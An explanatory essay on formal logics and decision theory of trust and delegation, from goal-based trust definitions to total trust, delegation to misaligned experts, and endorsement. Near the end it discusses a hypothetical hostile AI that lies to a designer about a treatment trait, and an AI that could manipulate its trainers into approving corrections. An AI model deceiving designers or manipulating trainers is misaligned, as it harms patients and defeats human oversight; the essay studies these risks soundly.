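A small table like this one assumes that Alice can't consider a Betty who gives yogurt a 50 per cent chance, and that neither Betty can be wrong about Alice. Type spaces can be less restrictive, since Mertens and Zamir (1985) constructed one that contains every consistent hierarchy of probabilistic beliefs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, with some qualifications about the language used, no model based on partitions is all-inclusive in this way. An extension of Hunter's model that used only sets of states would therefore always rule out some beliefs that an agent might have about another.

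Brandenburger and Keisler (2006) found a related obstacle for set-based beliefs, a paradox about two players, Ann and Bob. Call the strongest thing a player believes their assumption. Suppose Ann believes that Bob's assumption is "Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong." If the quoted statement is true, Ann knows her own mind and so believes it. But she also thinks it is Bob's assumption, so she believes that his assumption is right, which makes the statement false. If it is false, similar reasoning makes it true. They prove that no set-based type space can include, for each player, every assumption about the other that is expressible in a basic logical language about the types.

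A needs to find out which type B is. Dekel and Siniscalchi argue that a model should include only beliefs we could discover, at least in principle, from the bets people accept. Alice could offer Betty a bet that costs 1 and pays back 10 if the snack is yogurt. Betty would expect to gain if she thinks the chance of yogurt is above 0.1, which is exactly when she would use the spoon. Dekel and Siniscalchi warn, though, that adding bets changes the game and may change the beliefs too. For example, a bet on yogurt would give Betty a new reason to look in the bowl.

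## Trust as a belief about another's goals, abilities and intentions

Hunter's model predicts B's choice from B's ranking of states and the states A trusts B to tell apart. An older approach, which Cristiano Castelfranchi and Rino Falcone developed from 1998 onwards, uses neither a ranking nor a partition. Instead, A holds separate beliefs about what B can do, what B means to do and what would come of it. With Castelfranchi as a co-author, Herzig, Lorini and colleagues, in *Prolegomena for a logic of trust and reputation*, give the definition in four parts. A trusts B to do α in order to achieve φ if:

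1. A has the goal φ.
2. A believes that B is capable of doing α.
3. A believes that B has the power to achieve φ by doing α.
4. A believes that B intends to do α.

A customer who trusts a shop to send a parcel wants the parcel, and believes that the shop can send it, that it will arrive if sent, and that the shop intends to send it. Each belief can be wrong independently of the others, since the shop may be out of stock, the post may be on strike, or the shop may be a fraud. Trust also requires the goal, because a customer who didn't want the parcel would only be predicting that the shop will send it.

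These four conditions define an attitude, which Castelfranchi and Falcone call core trust. They distinguish it from reliance and delegation, as Nygren (2015) explains in *Trust Logics and Their Horn Fragments*. To rely on B, A must also believe that it depends on B, and must prefer having B do the job to doing it itself. The dependence can be weak, as when A could do the job but has better uses for the time. Delegation is the act of handing the job over. A may be forced to delegate to someone it doesn't trust, or may trust someone and never need to delegate.

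### The definition as a formula

Herzig, Lorini and colleagues write the definition in a logic with operators for time, belief, preference and action. Trust here and now becomes:

Pref_A Eventually φ ∧ Bel_A ¬After_B:α ⊥ ∧ Bel_A After_B:α φ ∧ Bel_A Pref_B Does_B:α ⊤

The sign ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not". ⊤ stands for a statement that is always true, and ⊥ for one that is always false.

| Part | How to read it |
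|---|---|
| Pref_A Eventually φ | A prefers futures in which φ is true at some point. |
| Bel_A ¬After_B:α ⊥ | "After_B:α" means "after every possible way for B to do α". Since ⊥ is never true, "After_B:α ⊥" holds only if B has no way to do α. A believes that this is not so, and therefore that B can do α. |
| Bel_A After_B:α φ | A believes that φ will be true after B does α, however B does it. |
| Bel_A Pref_B Does_B:α ⊤ | "Does_B:α ⊤" means that B is about to do α. A believes that B prefers this. |

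The third part can't replace the second, because if B has no way to do α, then anything is true "after every possible way" for B to do it, including φ. So a customer who knows that the shop is out of stock could still believe the third part.

The formula leaves out what B knows. Herzig and colleagues note that a thief has the power to open a safe only if he knows the combination. They suggest requiring B to believe that doing α will achieve φ, but don't include this in the formula.

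They also define a standing form of trust called dispositional trust. The customer may want nothing from the shop today but doesn't rule out wanting something later. Each belief about the shop then becomes conditional. For example, the customer believes that from now on, whenever the shop thinks the customer has ordered and paid, it will intend to send the goods. Herzig and colleagues consider this condition on B's intention the most delicate to specify. B might intend to do α whenever B believes that A wants it, or whenever B believes it is obligatory. The first option directly describes a trustee who does what A wants, whereas in Hunter's model we had to copy A's ranking into B's.

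### Trustees without intentions

People also rely on things that have no intentions. Nygren mentions trusting an alarm clock to ring at six, or a rickety chair to hold one's weight. Castelfranchi and Falcone allow this because their theory requires only the truster to have a mind. But the fourth part of the formula attributes a preference to B, which a chair doesn't have.

Replacing the fourth part with "Bel_A Does_B:α ⊤" is a better repair than saying that the clock "wants" to ring at six. That is harmless as a figure of speech, but we could equally say that a stone wants to fall. With the replacement, A simply believes that B is about to do α. In this logic an agent can always do what it is about to do, so the second part of the formula becomes redundant.

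A belief about B's intentions, however, lets A predict B's behaviour in circumstances A hasn't thought of, which a bare prediction that B will do α does not. If A believes that an assistant intends to wake it at six, A can expect the assistant to find another way when the phone is dead. A can't expect this of a clock with a flat battery.

Hunter's model has the same difficulty because it gives B a preference order, but the difficulty is easier to avoid there. The test uses only B's top-ranked action in each state, so if B is a device, A could list what B does in each state and leave out the preferences.

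### A smaller logic

Combining so many operators makes reasoning slow. Herzig, in *A minimal logic of trust* (2023), reduces action to two notions, controlling a fact and trying to change it. A fact's truth value changes exactly when some agent both controls the fact and tries to change it.

Suppose the heating is off and the window is open. One agent controls the heating and tries to turn it on and close the window. Another agent controls the window and does nothing. At the next moment the heating is on, but the window is still open because the first agent doesn't control it.

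An action is a list of facts to change and a list of facts to leave alone. B can perform it if B controls every fact on both lists. B is willing to perform it if B tries to change every fact on the first list and none on the second. The action causes φ if φ follows from B's being able and willing to perform it, whatever the other agents try to do.

Suppose A wants the heating to be on at the next moment, and considers trusting B to switch it. A believes that the heating is off, that B controls it, and that B is trying to change it. The definition then holds for the following reasons:

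- A has the goal, because the heating is on in all the futures A prefers.
- A believes that B can act, because B controls the only fact involved.
- A believes that B is willing, because B is trying to change that fact.
- A believes that B's action causes the result. The heating will change, and since it is off, it can only change to on. Nobody else can prevent this, because a second person trying to change it doesn't reverse the first change.

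So A trusts B. If A believed the heating was already on, A would expect the same action to turn it off, and the last step would fail.

Trusting B to keep something unchanged is harder. Suppose the window is closed and A wants it to stay closed, so B's action is to leave it alone. If a third agent also controls the window, that agent might open it whatever B does. B's action then doesn't cause the window to stay closed, so A can't trust B to keep it closed, however reliable B is.

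Herzig also defines two ways of not trusting. A mistrusts B when A does not believe that B is able and willing to act and that the action will work. A distrusts B when A believes that the action would work and that B could do it but is not willing to. Herzig describes mistrust as ignorance, but the formula also covers anyone A distrusts and anyone A knows to be incompetent.

Without beliefs, every formula in this logic reduces to one in ordinary propositional logic, and deciding whether a formula can be true is PSPACE-complete. For a standard logic of agency, the same problem is NEXPTIME-complete, which is believed to be harder. Herzig conjectures that adding beliefs doesn't increase the complexity. But this simpler logic can't express goals about knowledge. For example, it can express that A trusts B to shut the skylight, but not that A trusts B to let A know whether it is raining.

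### Probabilities over another's mind

These beliefs can vary in strength. In Castelfranchi and Falcone's theory, as Nygren presents it, A's degree of trust is the product of the strengths of three beliefs: that the action will work, that B can do it, and that B will do it. A should delegate the job if the expected benefit is greater than that of A doing it.

Suppose Alice is certain that a spoon prevents a mess, 90 per cent sure that Betty can handle one, and 80 per cent sure that she will use it. Alice's degree of trust is the product, 1 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. If a clean table is worth 10 to Alice and a messy one is worth nothing, letting Betty feed herself has an expected value of 7.2. If Alice feeds Betty, the table always stays clean, but the effort reduces the value to 8, so Alice should still do the feeding. The calculation is correct only if 80 per cent is the chance that Betty will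 use a spoon if she can. If Alice already took Betty's clumsiness into account in that figure, it is counted twice.

*Reasoning about Cognitive Trust in Stochastic Multiagent Systems* (Huang, Kwiatkowska and Olejnik, 2019) explains where such numbers could come from. Its model is a game in which chance may affect the results of actions. Each agent has a set of goals and one current intention, which determines how it acts. Other agents see its actions but not its goals or intentions. A therefore has preference functions over B, which, despite their name, are A's probabilities for the goals and intentions B might adopt.

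In their example, a different Alice has 10 dollars and Bob has 5. If she invests with him, he turns the 15 dollars into 40, and then either shares the money equally or keeps it all. Bob may be an investor, who cares about long-term profit, or an opportunist. Alice gives each a probability of ½. She thinks an investor would share with probability ¾ and an opportunist never would. Her degree of belief that Bob will share is therefore ½ × ¾ = ⅜.

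Beliefs change as agents watch each other. Bob starts with a probability of ⅔ that Alice is "active" and invests 90 per cent of the time, and ⅓ that she is "passive" and invests 30 per cent of the time. When she invests, he compares ⅔ × 0.9 = 0.6 with ⅓ × 0.3 = 0.1, and his probability that she is active rises to 0.6/(0.6 + 0.1) = 6/7. Huang and colleagues let an agent's intentions depend on such beliefs. Bob the investor shares only if his probability that Alice is active is above 0.7, so her decision to invest persuades him to share.

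The logic has two trust operators, each with a threshold such as "at least 0.9". To calculate either, A considers every history that fits what it has seen, works out a probability of success for each, and averages these using its beliefs:

- Competence trust uses the best result that B could bring about by adopting any intention open to B.
- Disposition trust uses the worst result among the intentions B might really adopt.

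Alice's competence trust in Bob to share is 1, because he could share whatever his goals are. Her disposition trust is ½, because the investor will share and the opportunist won't. Her disposition trust differs from her belief of ⅜ because it uses Bob's real rule for choosing intentions, while Alice wrongly thinks that an investor might keep the money. Huang and colleagues recognise that the trusting agent usually can't see this rule, and describe an alternative that uses that agent's own probabilities, which gives ⅜ again in this example.

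The difference affects whether Alice should invest. If she invests, she gets 20 dollars if Bob shares and nothing if he doesn't. If she doesn't invest, she has 10. At ½ she has no reason to prefer either option, while at ⅜ she expects only 7.50 from investing and should keep her money. Since she has to decide with the information she has, the alternative seems the better measure of her trust.

Huang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always decide whether a system satisfies a formula of this logic, even if the formula concerns only one agent's beliefs. Their proof uses machines that move between states by chance, for which related questions are already known to be undecidable. They also find three restricted versions that an algorithm can handle:

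- For formulas that look only a limited number of steps ahead, with limited nesting of beliefs, the problem takes at most exponential time and is PSPACE-hard.
- For long-run formulas about one agent's trust, without nesting, it is PSPACE-complete if that agent's beliefs satisfy a stability condition.
- Some formulas concern whether, once a permanent fact becomes true, an agent will with a given probability come to be certain of it. These take only polynomial time.

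They consider the first version the most practical basis for software.

### Trusting a statement

A customer choosing an online seller may know nothing about the seller's intentions and go by reviews, the retailer's rules or an earlier refund. Aldini, Ciabattoni and colleagues (2024), in *Support + Belief = Decision Trust*, object that models like those above fix in advance which mental features count, and that these are hard to estimate in practice. In their logic, any statement can be the basis for trust. A trusts ψ on the basis of φ if A believes φ and believes that φ supports ψ:

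T_φ ψ = B(φ) ∧ B(φ ⇝ ψ)

Here B( ) means "A believes". The formula φ ⇝ ψ, read "φ supports ψ", means that ψ is true in the most likely situations where φ is true. Hunter uses the same name for an unrelated relation that compares two agents' top-ranked actions.

The model divides states into groups, each with its own ordering by likelihood. At a given state, φ supports ψ if all the most likely φ-states in that state's group are also ψ-states. A believes whatever is true in every state it considers possible. Those states may be in a different group from the actual one, so A can be wrong about whether φ supports ψ. φ can also support ψ without guaranteeing it, so a customer can trust that delivery will be fast, on the basis that the seller is good, without believing outright that delivery will be fast.

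In the paper's main example, a customer has received a defective item. There are three possible situations, from most to least likely:

1. The seller is bad and gives a refund.
2. The seller is bad and gives no refund.
3. The seller is good and gives a refund.

In the most likely situation the seller is bad and gives a refund, so the defect supports both conclusions and the customer trusts them. Then the refund arrives, which rules out the second situation. Aldini and colleagues think the customer should now stop trusting that the seller is bad, since a refund counts in the seller's favour. Their model gives this result because it does not compare the first situation with the third, although it ranks the first at least as likely as the second and the second at least as likely as the third. With the second ruled out, the first and third both count as most likely, and the customer no longer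 trusts either that the seller is bad or that the seller is good.

This works only because the ordering isn't transitive. If the first situation were also more likely than the third, as one would expect, it would be the single most likely situation left, and the customer would still believe the seller is bad. The same happens with any transitive ordering of finitely many situations, including the plausibility rankings that Booth and Hunter use. This is reasonable, because the customer expected the refund all along. A refund would more naturally change the customer's mind if it were unexpected, and a transitive ordering can represent that by making "bad seller, no refund" the most likely situation at first.

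Trust in this logic doesn't require a goal. The customer "trusts" that the seller is bad but presumably doesn't want this to be true, so Castelfranchi and Falcone would call it a forecast.

### Shared values and verified ability

A record of past behaviour is little help in an unfamiliar situation. Chhogyal, Nayak and colleagues (2019), in *A Value-based Trust Assessment Model for Multi-agent Systems*, propose that an agent A deciding whether to trust an agent B should then consider whether B cares about the same things. They contrast trust based on shared concerns with trusting a car to start without knowing how it works. In their model, A's trust in B for a given action is the number of relevant values they share minus the number of A's values that conflict with B's.

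In one example, A has four values. B shares two of them and has two others, both of which conflict with a third value of A's. A's trust in B is 2 − 1 = 1, because they share two values and one of A's values conflicts with B's. By the same formula, B's trust in A is 2 − 2 = 0, because two of B's values conflict with A's.

Chhogyal and colleagues also consider chains of delegation. If A asks a carpenter for a red chair and the carpenter needs a painter, the carpenter must decide whose values the painter should share. A cautious carpenter counts only the values that all three share, while a bold one also counts those the painter shares with only A or only the carpenter. Both subtract every conflict the painter has with either A or the carpenter. In their example, the same painter scores −1 with a cautious carpenter, 0 with a bold one, and 1 with a carpenter who ignores A's values.

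Counting values gives each one the same weight, so a shared taste in colours can cancel out a disagreement about safety. Shared values also don't show that B is competent, since Betty may care about a clean table as much as Alice does but still mistake yogurt for candy.

Akintunde, Yazdanpanah and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Specification of Actual Trust in Multiagent Systems*, start from ability instead. They describe a delivery vehicle with an excellent record and a nearly flat battery, which nobody should trust with today's parcel. In their definition, A trusts a group of agents to bring about φ if two conditions hold:

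- In every state that A can't distinguish from the actual one, the group has some joint action that makes φ true at the next step, whatever everyone else does.
- φ is consistent with what all the members intend.

Under this definition, trust in a group can disappear when the group gains a member who intends the opposite. An existing model checker could verify the definition automatically, whereas some earlier verification logics take the trust relations as given.

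The check on ability is more convincing than the check on intentions. Agents declare their intentions publicly and never change them, so A has to take B's word about its intentions, which a swindler would lie about. Akintunde and colleagues note that finding out an agent's true intentions is still an open problem. The check on ability also counts the thief as able to open the safe, because it only requires that a suitable action exists in each state, not that the group knows which one it is.

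### Betty and the yogurt again

The table below compares the goal-based definition with the partition model, using the earlier example of one bowl from which Betty can eat with her fingers or a spoon. Alice's goal is to keep the dining table clean. The comparison uses the repaired, state-by-state version of Hunter's test. Except where noted, Alice is certain that the snack is yogurt. The last column shows whether there is an action, fingers or spoon, that Alice trusts Betty to take to keep the dining table clean.

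| Case | Partition model | Goal-based definition |
|---|---|---|
| Betty enjoys making a mess | no | no |
| There are no spoons | yes | no |
| Betty dislikes a mess and might take the yogurt for candy, but always uses a spoon out of habit | no | yes |
| The snack is candy, and Alice can't predict how Betty will eat it | yes | no |
| The snack may be either, and Betty recognises it and dislikes a mess | yes | no |

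In the first case, Alice distrusts Betty, in Herzig's terms, because she believes that a spoon would work and that Betty could use one, but that Betty intends to use her fingers.

If there are no spoons, Betty still passes Hunter's test, because eating with her fingers is her only option. The goal-based definition gives a better answer here, because it compares the result with a goal, and Alice can see that fingers will leave a mess. But a goal is either met or not met, so if Betty is going to throw the yogurt away, Alice can trust her to do that to keep the table clean, even if Alice would much rather it were eaten. To rule this out, Alice has to make eating the snack part of the goal.

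The partition model doesn't capture the habit in the third case. If Betty takes the snack for candy, her preferences don't favour either way of eating it, so she fails. With the goal-based definition, Alice can use anything she knows about what Betty will do, whether it comes from habit, obedience or a house rule.

The goal-based definition covers trusting Betty to do a particular thing, but in the last two cases Alice wants to leave the choice to her. When the snack is candy, either choice is fine, but Alice doesn't believe that Betty intends to use a spoon, or that she intends to use her fingers. Alice could avoid this problem by treating "eat the snack" as a single action, since every way of eating candy leaves the table clean.

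That doesn't work when the snack might be yogurt, because the formula requires every way of eating the snack to succeed, even ways Betty would never choose, such as eating yogurt with her fingers. Dispositional trust works better because Alice can believe that whenever Betty sees yogurt she will intend to use a spoon, and that any way of eating candy is harmless. Much as in dynamic epistemic logic, Alice can also have beliefs about Betty's beliefs, including that Betty knows whether the snack is yogurt. But Alice needs a separate conditional belief for each kind of snack that calls for a different action, whereas Hunter's model derives this information from Betty's preferences and the partition.

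For trust in a single action, the goal-based definition needs only a goal and some beliefs about that action, not the preferences or the partition. But one of those beliefs is that Betty will use the spoon, which is most of what Alice wanted to find out. Alice already has that belief if she has watched Betty eat yogurt a hundred times, but if Betty has never seen yogurt before, Alice has to get it from somewhere else, such as Betty's preferences or probabilities like those of Huang and colleagues.

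## Letting a better-informed agent decide

With probabilities, Alice no longer needs to know exactly what Betty will do. She can ask whether she expects to do at least as well by letting Betty choose as by making the choice herself.

Suppose the chance of yogurt is 0.3, and otherwise the snack is candy. As before, the penalty is 10 for a mess and 1 for washing a spoon. If Alice has to choose without looking in the bowl, using her fingers gives an average penalty of 0.3 × 10 = 3, while using a spoon always gives a penalty of 1, so she does best to use a spoon every time. If Betty has the same penalties as Alice and can tell the foods apart, she uses the spoon only for yogurt, and her average penalty is 0.3. Delegating to Betty therefore reduces Alice's average penalty by 0.7.

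Now suppose Betty mistakes yogurt for candy at a rate e, and never makes the opposite mistake. The average cost is

0.3 × [(1 − e) × 1 + e × 10] = 0.3(1 + 9e).

This is less than 1 as long as e is below about 0.26.

| Who chooses | Average cost to Alice |
|---|---|
| Alice, without looking | 1 |
| Betty, never wrong | 0.3 |
| Betty, wrong about one yogurt in ten | 0.57 |
| Betty, wrong about one yogurt in four | 0.975 |
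| Betty, wrong about every second yogurt | 1.65 |
| Betty, never wrong, but enjoys making a mess | 3 |

The last Betty eats everything with her fingers, as would a Betty who always mistook yogurt for candy. Malice and error are equally bad for Alice. If she thinks there is a chance q that Betty enjoys making a mess, and that Betty is otherwise faultless, her average loss is 0.3(1 + 9q), and she can accept a q of up to about 26 per cent.

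How much error Alice can accept also depends on how much she already knows. If the chance of yogurt were 0.9, a spoon would usually be right, so delegating to Betty would be better only if Betty missed fewer than about one yogurt in eighty.

Neither Hunter's test as written nor the state-by-state version measures the 0.7 that Alice gains from Betty's knowledge. The test as written fails even the faultless Betty, just as it failed the well-informed B in the umbrella example. The state-by-state version passes her, but it fails any Betty who might ever mistake yogurt for candy, whether she does so once in a hundred times or every time.

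### Asking instead of delegating

Alice could also ask Betty what the snack is and then choose the utensil herself. If Betty says "yogurt", it is yogurt. If she says "candy", the chance of yogurt falls from 0.3 to 0.3e/(0.3e + 0.7).

With e at 0.2, that chance is about 0.08. This is low enough for Alice to risk using her fingers, so she does what Betty would have done and has the same expected loss of 0.84. With e at 0.5, the chance is still about 0.18, and Alice uses a spoon whatever Betty says. Her loss is then 1, whereas her expected loss from delegating would have been 1.65. Alice can ignore bad advice if she knows how bad it is, but delegating to a bad decision-maker can leave her worse off.

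I. J. Good proved a general version of this in 1967. An agent that updates its probabilities correctly and then picks its best option never expects to lose by looking at free evidence first. David Blackwell had shown in 1953 that one source of evidence is at least as good as another for every decision-maker, whatever their payoffs, exactly when the second is equivalent to the first with noise added. For example, the Betty who misses half the yogurts reports as the Betty who misses a fifth would if three in eight of her "yogurt" reports were changed to "candy" at random.

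Good's theorem protects Alice when she does the reasoning. If she delegates, she relies on Betty's reasoning as well as Betty's eyesight.

### Total trust

Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021), in *Deference Done Better*, work out when delegation is safe in every possible decision. Their model has a finite set of states. In each one, the expert B has some probabilities, which may differ from state to state, so A may be unsure what B thinks. A has probabilities of its own. For any quantity X, such as the payoff of a bet, write E_A(X) for A's estimate (the average of X, weighted by A's probabilities) and E_B(X) for B's. A totally trusts B if, for every quantity X and every number t,

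E_A(X | E_B(X) ≥ t) ≥ t.

In words, if A learned only that B's estimate of something was at least t, A's own estimate would be at least t too.

The theorem is that A totally trusts B if and only if, in every decision problem, A expects to do at least as well by letting B choose as by picking any one option itself. A decision problem is a finite list of options, each with a payoff for A in every state. B chooses the option with the highest average payoff for A, according to B's probabilities.

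For half of the proof, suppose the inequality fails, so that when B's estimate of X is at least t, A's estimate is lower than t. Suppose also that the choice is between X and a fixed sum just below t. B takes X exactly when its estimate is at least t, and in those cases A would expect more from the fixed sum. A therefore does better by taking the fixed sum every time than by letting B decide.

We can restate two small examples from Dorst and colleagues using the snack. A thinks yogurt and candy are equally likely. The table shows the probability each expert gives to yogurt.

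| | If it is yogurt | If it is candy |
|---|---|---|
| Good expert | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Anti-expert | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Suppose A has to bet 1 at even odds on what the snack is. If A chooses alone, it expects to break even. If it lets the good expert choose, it always wins 1, and if it lets the anti-expert choose, it always loses 1. A totally trusts the good expert, which is closer to the truth than A whichever snack it is. The anti-expert violates the inequality because its probability for yogurt reaches 0.8 only when there is no yogurt.

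The two experts are equally good at choosing the utensil, though. Both always put the chance of yogurt above 0.1, so both always use a spoon, as A would. Total trust has to cover every decision because an expert that is safe for one may be disastrous for another.

### Experts unsure of their own judgement

A more obvious principle of deference is Reflection, which requires an agent who learns exactly what the expert thinks to think the same. If A satisfies Reflection, A will also be happy to delegate to the expert. But Reflection fails when the expert is unsure whether it is the expert, which can easily happen if "the expert" means whoever in the group reasons best.

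Dorst, in *Evidence*, illustrates the problem with a panel of two people, you and Imani, one of whom is the expert. Imani is certain that she is the expert, while you think it equally likely to be either of you. Suppose you learn that the expert, whoever that is, thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that Imani is the expert. By Reflection, you should continue to think so too. But Imani is certain that she is the expert, so the expert must be you, and the probability that it is Imani should be zero.

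Learning the expert's exact opinion can give you information that the expert didn't have. Total trust avoids this problem by using thresholds. If an expert's confidence rises and falls with the truth, learning that it is at least 70 per cent confident of a claim is never evidence against the claim, but learning that it is exactly 70 per cent confident can be, because this also rules out any higher confidence.

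A common repair, New Reflection, is to adopt the opinion the expert would have after learning that it was the expert. New Reflection is too weak, because A can satisfy it towards an expert that A knows always leans towards the wrong answer. The anti-expert in the table is such an expert, yet it would know what the snack was as soon as it learned which of its two possible opinions was the expert's.

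Dorst had earlier proposed a threshold rule for yes-or-no claims only, including claims conditional on other claims, and conjectured that it would be enough. With the help of a computer search, Dorst and colleagues found a counterexample in which A follows the rule for every such claim, but B accepts a bet that A should refuse.

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | Estimated value of the bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
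| Payoff of the bet | 29 | −3 | −13 | |
| A's probabilities | 0.17 | 0.56 | 0.27 | −0.26 |
| B's, in state 1 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 6.9 |
| B's, in state 2 | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.3 |
| B's, in state 3 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.6 |

B takes the bet in every state, and A expects to lose as a result. The failure appears only when estimating a quantity with three different values, so the inequality has to cover quantities as well as claims.

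### Information that does not form a partition

The bathwater example showed that an agent's ability to distinguish states doesn't always divide them into cells. This matters for delegation too. Suppose the water is at 36, 37 or 38 degrees, each equally likely, and B can't distinguish temperatures one degree apart. At 36 degrees B rules out only 38, at 38 it rules out only 36, and at 37 it rules out nothing. B otherwise has the same probabilities as A.

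Someone offers a bet that pays 2 if the water is at 36 or 38 degrees and loses 3 if it is at 37. A has no information about the temperature and should accept, with an average gain of (2 + 2 − 3)/3 = ⅓. At 36 degrees, B thinks 36 and 37 equally likely, expects to lose ½, and declines. The same happens at 38. At 37, B thinks all three temperatures equally likely, expects to gain ⅓, and accepts. B accepts only at 37, where the bet loses 3, so B's average loss across the three temperatures is 1. A should therefore not delegate to B, even though B knows more than A at two of the temperatures and no less at the third.

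B goes wrong because it doesn't reason about its own uncertainty. If B noticed that it had ruled nothing out, it could work out that the water was at 37 degrees. B couldn't make this mistake with a partition, because it would have the same information at every state it considered possible.

Dorst and colleagues credit John Geanakoplos (1989) with the first study of when such information is still worth having. For an agent that starts from given probabilities and rules states out, three conditions together are enough:

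- It never rules out the actual state.
- In every state it considers possible, it would rule out at least as much as it does now.
- If two of its possible sets of remaining states overlap, one contains the other.

The bather breaks the second and third conditions. A Betty who always smells yogurt when it is there, but draws no conclusion when she smells nothing, satisfies all three. She is left with {yogurt} when she smells it and {yogurt, candy} when she doesn't, so her information doesn't form a partition either, but A can't expect to lose by letting her use it.

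The bather can also safely let B decide more ordinary questions. Suppose adding cold water gains 1 at 38 degrees, loses 1 at 36 and makes no difference at 37. B adds it at 38 and not at 36, for an average gain of ⅓, while A would expect an average gain of zero from choosing without knowing the temperature.

### Trust on a single subject

Dorst and colleagues therefore also define a local form of total trust, which covers only quantities that depend on the answer to one question. They prove that if A is willing to delegate every decision about the question to B, then A totally trusts B on it, and they conjecture the converse.

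*Local Trust*, an essay based on their paper, has an example in which a forecaster always gives one of four probabilities of rain. The table shows how often A expects each forecast, and the probability A would assign to rain after hearing it.

| Forecast | How often | A's probability after hearing it |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1/15 | 100% |
| 75% | 1/3 | 70% |
| 25% | 2/5 | 25% |
| 0% | 1/5 | 0% |

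Before any forecast, A gives rain a 40 per cent chance. If A learns that the forecast is at least 75 per cent, A's probability of rain rises to 75 per cent, as total trust requires. But if A learns that the forecast is exactly 75 per cent, it rises only to 70 per cent, so Reflection fails, even though the forecaster may be certain that it is the expert.

A bet that wins 28 if it rains and loses 72 if it doesn't is worth taking only if the chance of rain is above 72 per cent. On its own, A declines the bet and gains nothing. If the forecaster decides for A, it takes the bet after the two higher forecasts, for an average gain of 1.2. If A hears the forecast and then decides, it corrects for the forecaster's overconfidence by taking the bet only when the forecast is 100 per cent, and its average gain rises to about 1.87. Delegation makes most sense when A can't hear the forecast in time, or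 when hearing it costs more than the correction would gain.

### When the expert has other aims

All these results assume that B chooses according to A's payoffs. Alice may totally trust the Betty who enjoys making a mess, since that Betty is never wrong about the snack, but Alice still loses 3 when Betty decides. Total trust is a thorough account of trust in B's knowledge, but it justifies trusting B to act only if B also wants what A wants.

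Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, let B have its own values. They prove that A can be willing to delegate every decision to B only if B would share every strict preference between actions that A would have after learning B's beliefs and values. To see why, suppose that, for some beliefs and values B might have, A would prefer the first of two actions and B the second. We can then construct a choice between two plans that differ only if B has those beliefs and values, and A does better making that choice itself. The proof assumes that such plans are available and that B is certain of its own beliefs and values.

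Single decisions are more forgiving. In one of their set-ups, a box holds −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability, and leaving it shut is worth 0. Opening it blind gains A 2 on average. B first learns one amount that is not in the box. A's average gain then depends on what B wants:

| B's values | When B opens the box | A's average gain |
|---|---|---|
| the same as A's | unless it has ruled out 8 | 2.33 |
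| 4 higher than A's for any opened box | always | 2 |
| 3 lower than A's for any opened box | only if it has ruled out −5 | 1.83 |

The eager B ignores what it has learned, so A neither gains nor loses by delegating to it. The reluctant B passes up gains that A wanted. If A thinks the two are equally likely, delegating is worth about 1.92, and A should open the box itself.

Herrmann and colleagues add a third consideration, reach, because B may have options that A lacks. Suppose A will face one of three boxes at random, with average contents of 2, 0 and −1.67, and can leave the last one shut. A's position is then worth about 0.67. If B would face one of five boxes, the same three and two more that average 2.5 and 5, B's position is worth 1.9. A could let B decide and keep a fee of more than 1, and A would still get more than by deciding alone.

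A's uncertainty about B's aims also affects how much A should tell B. In *Friend or Foe*, Fudenberg and Liang (2025) consider a designer who consults an AI system about a treatment that helps 40 per cent of patients. Treating a patient who needs it is worth 1, treating one who doesn't is worth −1, and not treating is worth 0. Without advice, the designer treats nobody. The designer shows the AI a trait that splits patients into groups of 40 and 60 per cent, and asks how the trait relates to the need for treatment.

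In the best case, the patients who need treatment are exactly those in the smaller group and the AI reports this, for an average payoff of 0.4. In the worst case, the facts are the same but the AI reports that two-thirds of the larger group need treatment and nobody in the smaller group does. This fits the known total of 40 per cent, so the designer can't detect the lie, treats the larger group and gets −0.6. If these were the only two cases, the designer should consult the AI only if the chance of the worst case were below 40 per cent.

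Fudenberg and Liang show that the designer can limit the damage by giving the AI less information. If only a quarter of patients need treatment and the trait picks out 1 per cent of them, a hostile AI can cause the mistreatment of at most that 1 per cent, but a friendly AI can't help more than 1 per cent either.

### Endorsement

The researcher Abram Demski defines a relation that does not assume shared values from the start. In *Meaning and Agency* and *Legitimate Deliberation*, A endorses B on some matter if A, on learning B's conclusion, would take it as its own. There are three versions:

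- For beliefs, A's probability for a claim, given that B's is p, is also p.
- For values, A's estimate of how good something is, given B's estimate, is the same as B's.
- For decisions, A would choose an option on learning that it was B's best guess at the right choice.

The version for decisions gives the right answer for Betty without a separate account of what she knows and what she wants. Suppose Alice learns only which utensil Betty has picked. If Betty sometimes misses yogurt, Alice can infer from "spoon" that there is yogurt, and "fingers" makes yogurt unlikely enough for Alice to agree, provided that e is below about 0.26. If Betty enjoys making a mess, Alice learns nothing from "fingers", so she would still choose a spoon and doesn't endorse the choice. When there are only two options, A endorses both possible choices exactly when A expects to do at least as well by delegating to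 B as by fixing either option in advance. With more options, endorsement is stricter, because B might reliably pick A's second-best option and still do much better than A could without B's information.

The version for values is less useful. If Alice is certain that she values a mess at −10, learning that Betty enjoys messes won't change her mind, and she can endorse Betty's valuation only if it already matches hers. She can learn from Betty only if she is unsure of her own values, as she might be if Betty has had to clean up yogurt and she never has.

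The version for beliefs is the same as Reflection, so it fails for the forecaster and for Imani's panel. One commenter on *Meaning and Agency* recommended total trust instead, noting that this means handing all decisions to someone certain to have the same basic preferences. Total trust would handle modest experts correctly but would again assume shared values.

Another commenter disproved Demski's expectation that endorsement would be transitive when A compares advisers. Suppose two advisers look at a hidden coin. The first misreports it 25% of the time and the second 1% of the time. A third adviser says "1" if the second is wrong and "0" otherwise. A follows the first adviser over the third, because the third's report alone reveals nothing about the coin, and follows the second over the first. But if A hears the second and third together and the third says "1", A should do the opposite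 of what the second says. A therefore can't give its advisers a fixed ranking, because the value of each one's report depends on which others A hears.

Demski also points out in *Legitimate Deliberation* that people don't endorse all their own future opinions, since they forget things, such as what they had for lunch, and sometimes get drunk. A system built to maximise people's endorsement would also probably find odd cases in which they endorse things they shouldn't. Demski therefore distinguishes endorsement from legitimacy, which is whatever people ought to endorse. He wants an AI to accept later corrections only if they come about legitimately, because an AI that endorsed every future correction could manipulate its trainers into approving of the manipulation.

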